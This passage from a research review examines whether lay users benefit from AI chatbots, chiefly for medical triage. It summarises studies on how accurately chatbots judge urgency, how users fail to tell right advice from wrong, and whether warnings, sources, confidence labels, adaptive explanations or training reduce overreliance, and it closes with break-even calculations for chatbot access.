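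When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if chatbot users named one about a third of the time, the control group did so a little under half the time. The control group was also better at naming the more serious conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags". But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of these responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

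On their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That is a fair summary of how well people named conditions, but the chatbots had no detectable effect on how well people chose where to go for help. That choice probably matters more, because someone who goes to hospital for the wrong reason will still see a doctor there.

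The control group may also no longer reflect how people look up symptoms. AI-written summaries of search results were in limited use in 2024, and people who search for their symptoms today are more likely to read one.

### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the chatbots had mentioned, which shows how much was lost at each stage.

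| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot's side of the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the relevant condition came up in about 26 fewer cases per 100 in the conversations than when the chatbot was given the full scenario. It appeared in participants' answers in at least 34 fewer cases per 100 than in the conversations.

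Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked about that, but a lay user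 has no reason to know it matters.

The second loss happened when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants chose only slightly better than chance.

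Participants often underrelied on the chatbot by ignoring its correct suggestions. Even if every relevant condition in their final answers came from the chatbot, they listed one after only about half of the conversations in which it had mentioned one. The researchers did not penalise wrong guesses, so participants would have scored about 69% by copying down every condition the chatbot mentioned. Excessive trust is therefore a poor description of this trial, although some participants did defer too easily, including one who explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions, and some redirected the conversation after the chatbot had misunderstood them.

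The fall from 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for people using them probably exaggerates how much worse the models did with ordinary users. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, and a model could improve its score by listing many. Participants may have cared more about what to do than about what the illness was called. An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison "somewhat misleading" because people experienced with language models had probably written the queries used to test the models alone. The comparison with the control group avoids this problem, since both groups were ordinary people answering the same questions.

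Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of medical exam questions about a condition correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer in the matching scenario. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

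Participants' own opinions were not a much better guide. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) surveyed 546 Chinese adults who had asked a chatbot about symptoms. People who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also felt better able to judge how serious their symptoms were. Ding and Wang call this "calibrated illness appraisal", but they did not compare anyone's judgement with a correct answer.

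### Recognising bad medical advice

People do better when they only have to judge a chatbot's advice than when they must first draw it out, as Bean and colleagues' participants had to. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 15 short chatbot exchanges to 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland. The exchanges covered chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. The chatbot's advice was accurate in ten and inaccurate in five.

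On average, 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. If agreeing with advice counts as following it, d′ is about 1.4, higher than in Skitka's flight simulator or any of Shaw and Nave's groups. Age, confidence in understanding health information and experience with medical chatbots were not significantly related to trust. The chatbot's tone made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects.

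People caught some errors more often than others. The bad advice about heartburn was rejected by 77% and the bad advice about a child's fever by 71%, but only 42% rejected the bad advice about chest pain, and the same share rejected the bad advice about headache with disturbed vision. More than a third thought the headache advice was accurate. Each figure comes from a single example, so it may reflect the example's wording more than its subject, but a mistake about chest pain can be fatal.

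Errors were easier to spot in this study than they usually are, because Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write deliberately inaccurate advice and asked participants outright whether each answer was accurate. Few people ask themselves that when they read a chatbot's reply. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves, without having a clinician check them. Participants said what they would do about somebody else's made-up symptoms.

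An older study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict these results. The researchers took real questions from a website where doctors answer the public, had a language model also answer them, and asked four doctors to rate the model's answers for accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 lay people then judged a selection of answers. They could not tell the model's answers from the doctors', and rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they were likely to follow the low-accuracy advice.

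However, "low accuracy" covered a wide range. The doctors who judged accuracy answered yes, maybe or no for each response, and one "yes" with three "maybes" put a response in the low group. Some of these responses may have been vague rather than wrong. The doctors' replies were also short forum posts, some badly written, so they were not especially hard to match. Participants rated the model's high-accuracy answers above the doctors' replies, which suggests they may have noticed some difference in quality.

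The two studies are consistent if people judge medical advice mainly by whether it sounds plausible. Deliberately bad advice often sounds wrong, while a vague or incomplete answer from a real model usually doesn't. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) found more direct support for this explanation. They showed 1,502 American adults advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of it was what people commonly expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Other advice was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux when the details made a heart attack unlikely.

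Participants found the surprising advice less credible, especially about chest pain. They found the nurse more credible than either AI, but whether the advice was surprising affected its credibility about as much as the source did, and sometimes more. Judging advice by its plausibility therefore also leads people to reject correct advice that surprises them, which may be the advice they most need.

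What people report doing also suggests some caution. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 said they had followed the advice, and 12 said they had cross-checked it. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Not checking the advice is less worrying if people don't act on it, but the survey's headline figures don't show whether the people who didn't check were the same people who didn't follow the advice.

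### Current health chatbots tested without users

Most tests of newer models have not involved lay users. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of cases, known as triage. They wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms.

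ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of responses about emergencies, typically recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. In 64.8% of responses about cases that people could safely monitor at home, it recommended more care than necessary, but never an emergency department visit.

The 51.6% figure comes from responses to only four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of those 64 responses, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. It missed none in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, which lowers the overall rate to 17% of 192 responses. Neither percentage shows what share of real emergencies it would miss, because that depends on which emergencies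 people ask about.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a banner offering a crisis line appeared inconsistently. It appeared for only four of 14 additional or reworded descriptions of suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Users can't learn when to depend on a safeguard this inconsistent.

The way researchers ask the question also affects the error rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026) gave the basic versions of the same cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original format required the models to pick one of four letters and forbade them to ask questions. In that format, they underestimated the urgency of the four emergency descriptions in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the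 cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a letter.

All of those free-text "errors" were advice to be seen the same day, which falls between two points on the scoring scale. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the measured error rate comes from the test format. But somebody struggling to breathe needs to know whether "today" means now, so the ambiguity is a problem for patients as well as for the people marking the answers. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region.

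*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) found that models differed in how well they judged the urgency of breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of urgency in 77.3% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT recommended too little care in 8% of responses, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%.

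Researchers choose what information the model receives in these tests, so the tests leave out the incomplete descriptions that caused trouble in Bean and colleagues' trial. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) came closer to those conditions by revealing the patient's story in stages. It tested 11 models with a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the responses stuck to asking, and many recommended care too early. Asked about dizziness with no further details, ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care advice and a long list of emergency signs before its questions, so a dizzy user might stop reading before reaching them.

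### People with real symptoms

A chatbot that leads the questioning can make up for some of what users leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 people to one of five versions of a Google system in the Fitbit app. The participants described their own symptoms to it between June 2025 and April 2026. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either with standard medical questions or with questions the model chose.

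The researchers judged accuracy by whether the system's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that a participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The four versions that led the questioning were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The system also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians could not examine the patient or ask their own questions.

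SymptomAI therefore addresses the first loss in Bean and colleagues' trial, the information that never reached the chatbot, but not the second, which occurred when participants had trouble choosing from a list of about two diagnoses. SymptomAI's accuracy score measures the system's list of five diagnoses, and a person may still act on the first when the right one is fourth.

People don't always act on good advice about urgency, either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review that covers more than chatbots, describes one tool for which 53% of users whose cases it classed as emergencies did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere or recovered. None of the studies in the review reported a serious injury attributable to an AI tool, but in the studies that reported how often the tools recommended too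 little care, they did so in 2% to 17.2% of cases.

None of this newer work repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison using a 2026 model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) gave all participants the same app and varied only the instructions to the model, so it compares chatbots with one another, not with people's usual sources. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

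The largest experiment on chatbot access took place at a public hospital in China. During a month with more than 10,000 outpatient visits, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. It attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

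Consultations followed the same pattern. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. These averages include the many patients who never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably several times larger. Total spending did not change. Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

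Chen and colleagues found no evidence of worse health in the short term. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant and may not mean they were healthier. The researchers don't say whether patients gained overall, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful. Every patient also had an appointment with a doctor, who could correct the chatbot's mistakes, so the results may not hold for people who use a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor at all.

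## Whether warnings, confidence scores, sources and added effort help

Before restricting access to a chatbot, a company could add links to sources, mark doubtful answers, display a warning, make users wait or teach them how the system fails. The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that no such change is enough.

A measure such as a warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which raises d′, or it can merely make them warier, so that they reject more right answers too. Some experiments on warnings can't separate the two effects because they didn't compare how people responded to right and wrong answers.

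### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In principle, readers can use an explanation to find the faulty step in an answer, and a source to check the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-option factual questions using prepared responses from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

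Explanations made people follow more answers of both kinds. The share of right answers followed rose from 67% to 78%, and the share of wrong ones from 78% to 83%. Sources without an explanation raised the first figure to 73% and lowered the second to 68%, so they improved discrimination rather than making people warier. (People followed more wrong answers than right ones at the outset because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

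Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually ended up wrong. All the links in the study were real and most were accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and sources raised people's confidence even when Theta was wrong. Invented or irrelevant links might therefore do harm, but Kim and colleagues did not test any.

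Whether sources, explanations or both work best depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Theta was right half the time, and people using it answered about 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 72% correctly with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. On the same assumption, sources alone would do better than explanations alone only if the chatbot was right less than about three-quarters of the time.

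Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. But none of the right answers contained one, so nobody knows how many right answers people would reject because of a highlighted contradiction.

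### Confidence scores

A chatbot's even tone removes a cue about which answers to doubt, and a confidence score could restore it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled with high, moderate or low confidence. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label matched its accuracy on eight puzzles (high confidence when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and showed moderate confidence on the other five.

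Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw suggestions labelled with high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. The following percentages are converted from the odds the researchers reported. Among people who first answered wrongly and then received the right answer, about 65% ended up right if the label showed high confidence, but only 14% if it showed low confidence. Among people who first answered correctly and then received a wrong answer, about 32% ended up wrong if the label showed high confidence and 12% if it showed low confidence. The reversed labels led some people to follow errors, but they did more damage by leading people to ignore good advice.

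Even a confidence label that is unrelated to accuracy can do harm. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks 30 answers as doubtful at random. A user who rejects those 30 answers and gets half of those questions right alone would finish with 71 right answers on average, nine fewer than by accepting everything. If the chatbot had marked only its 20 wrong answers, the same user would get 90 right.

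Apart from the moderate ones, the fitting labels in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment always matched the truth, which can't be guaranteed for any real chatbot. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave confidence ratings that had little relation even to their own internal probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues also used different puzzles for the fitting and the backwards labels, in a fixed order, so the puzzles may explain part of the gap in results. The experiment is good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but it is still unclear whether developers can supply labels reliable enough to act on.

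Hedging in words, too, helps only if the chatbot hedges on the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

### Three measures tried side by side

Most researchers test one measure at a time, each on a different task, so their results are hard to compare. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three measures on the same tasks in a preregistered experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. They received a small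 bonus for being right.

One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with highlights on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what it implied.

On the reasoning questions, people who disagreed with plain advice switched to it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%, which raises d′, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, from about 0.26 to 0.70. Highlighting reduced how often people followed wrong advice to 38%, but it also reduced how often they followed right advice to 52%, so most of its effect seems to be that people became warier of advice in general. When the answer was withheld, the figures were 58% for right advice and 37% for wrong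 advice.

A one-line reminder therefore did better than two more elaborate designs, but the result is fragile. It only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. It did not recur in the jar task, where no intervention significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad. No group was significantly more accurate in the end than the group given plain advice on either task.

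The jar experiment also showed that added effort can backfire. When people had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves, the share who moved at all toward good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and toward bad advice from 85% to 57%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think the advice was worth doing the arithmetic for. Participants rated the advice as less helpful under all three interventions, and highlighting also made them think it was less accurate.

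### General disclaimers

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three patients and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for a different diagnosis. About half were shown ChatGPT's standard warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

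That is weaker evidence against warnings than the title implies. Students in both groups rarely followed the advice, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The results are compatible with it halving or doubling the odds of a change. The researchers also made every case ambiguous between the two diagnoses, so they could not measure whether students followed good advice more often than bad. Lay users might respond differently because they have less knowledge with which to judge a chatbot's argument.

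More strongly worded warnings may not help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the project, urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A fixed disclaimer is unlikely to help much, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike and so doesn't help readers tell them apart. It can raise d′ only if it gets people to examine the answer and they are able to judge it. The law school questions could be solved by careful reading, which may be why a reminder helped there. A reminder under an answer about drug interactions doesn't give readers the knowledge they need to judge it.

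Repetition should weaken the effect of disclaimers further, as it does with false alarms. Bo and colleagues therefore expect disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users. There is very little direct evidence. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) attributes the weak effect of disclaimers in a survey of 52 people to habituation, but each respondent saw only about ten short texts in one sitting. Respondents also rated the disclaimer's "influence" at 3.12 out of 5 for texts that had no disclaimer, compared with 3.26 for texts with a banner at the top, so the ratings probably measured something else. Some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

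Medical disclaimers may be getting rarer. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more.

### Prompts to check, and a required first guess

In Liao and Sundar's experiment with the false health assistant, some participants saw only a small icon warning that information might be wrong, some could click a button to check the answer, and some had to click it before going on. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

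People who chose to click may already have had doubts. The experiment included no true answers, so it could not test whether checking would restore trust in them, as a good verification tool should. Such a tool also needs reliable facts for every question users might ask, and someone has to supply them.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists two other strategies researchers have tried: delaying the AI's advice and asking people to decide for themselves first. Someone who has committed to an answer will at least notice when the chatbot disagrees. But Bo and colleagues asked every participant to answer first, as did Fregosi and colleagues, so neither experiment shows how much this helps. Answering first clearly doesn't eliminate overreliance. Bo and colleagues' participants still switched to the wrong advice more than half the time when it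 came without a safeguard, and Ren's students, who also answered first, accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### Assistants that adapt to the user's trust

The same explanation might persuade a distrustful user to take good advice and a trusting user to take bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore varied what an assistant showed users according to how much they trusted it. Lay participants answered 30 science questions and doctors diagnosed 30 patients. After each problem they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

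The doctors' trust in the assistant predicted their mistakes. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

In the adaptive version, the assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was below 5 and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The researchers tried this mostly with simulated advice, then with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answering science questions for lay people. With the language model, people with low trust rejected 44% of the right answers they had initially disagreed with, down from 65%. People with high trust followed 42% of the wrong ones, down from 56%.

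The adaptive version reduced mistakes overall instead of only trading one kind for the other. Across all the moments when trust was very low or very high, the sum of the rates of rejecting right answers and following wrong ones was 83.5% without adaptation and 68.2% with it. This means the gap between the share of right answers people followed and the share of wrong answers they followed grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. In the experiments with simulated advice, showing the same explanations every time helped less and sometimes made people's decisions worse.

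The researchers also tested delays with simulated advice. Making highly trusting people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced their mistakes, but showing distrustful people "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice didn't reduce theirs. A pause probably helps more when people already have an answer to think about, though the groups' different levels of trust could also explain the results. People given supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so part of the benefit of those reasons may have come from the wait.

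An everyday chatbot would need an estimate of how much its user trusts it, and few people would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and no method detected very high or very low trust well. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, who learned the right answer every time. High trust is also appropriate when an assistant is reliable enough to justify it.

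### Teaching people how chatbots fail

Teaching could reach users whichever chatbot they choose. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 final-year Estonian school pupils either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with real ChatGPT answers, half of which were wrong.

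Pupils who had read the longer text, about the chatbot's failings, followed 49% of the wrong answers, and the others followed 56%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the readers of the longer text also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% for the others. Their d′ was about 0.37, against 0.73 for the others. The sample is tiny, and Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with simpler AI systems in which short texts did reduce overreliance. Still, the results are what one would expect if the pupils had learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes but not how to find them.

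Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French school in which pupils aged 13 to 15 wrote prompts, judged the answers and tried again. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested prompts, three of which left out information the chatbot needed. When pupils used one of these three, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether answers were correct, and scored modestly higher.

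The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop taught pupils to notice when an answer did not address the question, which is easier than noticing a false statement in a relevant answer.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tried to teach people which questions to ask a chatbot rather than which answers to believe. In their trial with 592 Australian adults without a university education, a short animation or a set of images made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, without affecting their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. This may be a more realistic aim, because people can usually tell that chest pain is serious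 before they read the answer. However, the trial measured only intentions, and avoiding the chatbot helps people only if they then ask someone better qualified.

People can still be misled by chatbot errors after long training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy teaching. Doctors who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

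### What remains untested

These experiments suggest that the fourth premise is partly right. Sources and adaptive explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a simple reminder may have done so on one task, but in each case people still followed about 40% or more of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave got a larger improvement by paying people and correcting them immediately, which a chatbot company can't do for most questions.

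However, the premise covers more than these experiments do. Researchers mostly tested one measure at a time, but a company could combine several and also train its model to guess less often. A measure may also remove most of the harm while barely changing the percentage of wrong answers people follow, if it stops them from following the few that could cause serious injury.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures over months of ordinary use. The longest gap between a measure and its test was two days, in Clerc and colleagues' study. The studies therefore don't show whether people still read a reminder after seeing it many times, keep opening sources after the first few have supported the chatbot's answers, or switch from a chatbot that makes them wait to one that doesn't. Over months, people might also learn how reliable a chatbot's confidence scores are, which would make inaccurate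 scores less harmful.

Early results can be misleading. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real and discussing them with an AI. They did 21% better with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided judgement of new items had declined by 15%. A single session would have shown only the benefit, although the study tested the AI's help rather than a safeguard.

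The table shows the share of answers people followed without each measure and then with it, except where another comparison is noted. Several of the changes could be due to chance, and the tasks differ too much to rank the measures fairly.

| Measure | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | −0.33 → −0.17 | More confidence in wrong answers |
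| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | −0.33 → 0.15 | 11 to 30 seconds a question |
| Confidence label, backwards → fitting (Fregosi and colleagues) | 14% → 65% of people first wrong ended right | 32% → 12% of people first right ended wrong | not comparable | Harm if the label is inaccurate |
| Reminder to verify, reasoning (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 0.26 → 0.70 | Advice seems less helpful |
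| Highlighted words, reasoning (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 0.26 → 0.36 | More time; advice seems less helpful and less accurate |
| Answer withheld, reasoning (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 0.26 → 0.53 | More time; advice seems less helpful |
| Answer withheld, jars (Bo and colleagues) | 91% → 67% | 85% → 57% | 0.30 → 0.26 | Nearly twice the relative time |
| Standard ChatGPT warning (Kıyak and colleagues) | not measured | not measured | not measured | Almost none |
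| Button to check the answer (Liao and Sundar) | not tested | Trust fell among those who clicked | not measured | A click and some reading |
| Explanations adapted to trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | 35% → 56% when trust was low | 56% → 42% when trust was high | not comparable | Rating one's trust after every answer |
| Text on how ChatGPT fails (Puppart and Aru) | 81% → 63% | 56% → 49% | 0.73 → 0.37 | Four minutes, and right answers lost |
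| Workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | not measured | not measured | not measured | Two hours |

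## Whether access leaves users better or worse off

The third premise of the argument for restriction, that access leaves lay users worse off, doesn't follow from their being poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. As the invented example of 100 answers showed, even someone who accepts every answer can gain from a chatbot that is right often enough. Experiments let us estimate how often is enough.

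### The break-even point

Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives the figures needed: participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI, 71.0% with a right chatbot and 31.5% with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, people with access should solve, in percentage terms,

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

This is higher than 45.8 when *p* is above (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36. Access therefore raises average accuracy if the chatbot is right on more than about 36% of the questions. The third experiment allows the same calculation.

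| Participants | Without AI | With a right chatbot | With a wrong chatbot | Break-even accuracy | Expected score if the chatbot is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% | 67% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% | 65% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% | 77% |

Payment and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers, but those people needed a more accurate chatbot to benefit because they could solve more of the puzzles themselves. The break-even points are rough, since the margin of error on the 64.2% alone means the last one could be anywhere from about 34% to 71%.

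The calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, that all errors are equally harmful, and that the puzzles resemble the questions people ask chatbots. The first assumption matters less than it may seem. People may well check less when a chatbot is seldom wrong, but even if they became so careless that they failed every puzzle the chatbot got wrong, the break-even point in the first experiment would rise to about 65% (45.8 / 71.0). With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would still solve about 64% of the puzzles.

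The puzzles are a bigger problem, because they are designed to cause mistakes. Without help, people do much better on many everyday questions than on these puzzles, so a chatbot must be more accurate to help them with those questions.

### Rare, severe errors

The break-even calculation also treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a question would otherwise do nothing. A right answer is worth one unit to them, and acting on a wrong one costs *c* units. Following the chatbot then pays on average only if

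*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a chatbot has to be right more than half the time to leave users better off. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the chatbot has to be right more than 90% of the time, and if it does 99 times as much, more than 99%. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with a chatbot almost stop saying "I don't know", so some will act on a wrong answer when they would otherwise have done nothing, which is often the safer choice.

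A very rare error can outweigh many small gains if it does enough harm. In an invented example, people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions, and access gives them 20,000 more right answers, each of which saves time worth $2. The total gain is $40,000. If one wrong answer causes an injury that the victim would have paid $100,000 to avoid, the group is $60,000 worse off, even though thousands of people gained and only one lost. The gains would equal the losses if there were one such injury per 250,000 questions.

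Experiments of ordinary size can't detect very rare injuries. Researchers would have to follow about 300,000 questions without seeing an injury before they could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. Rare benefits are just as hard to detect. A trial of a few hundred people would probably miss a case in which a chatbot recognises a stroke and persuades someone to call an ambulance, though that one answer may do more good than 10,000 correct recipes.

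### What people would otherwise do

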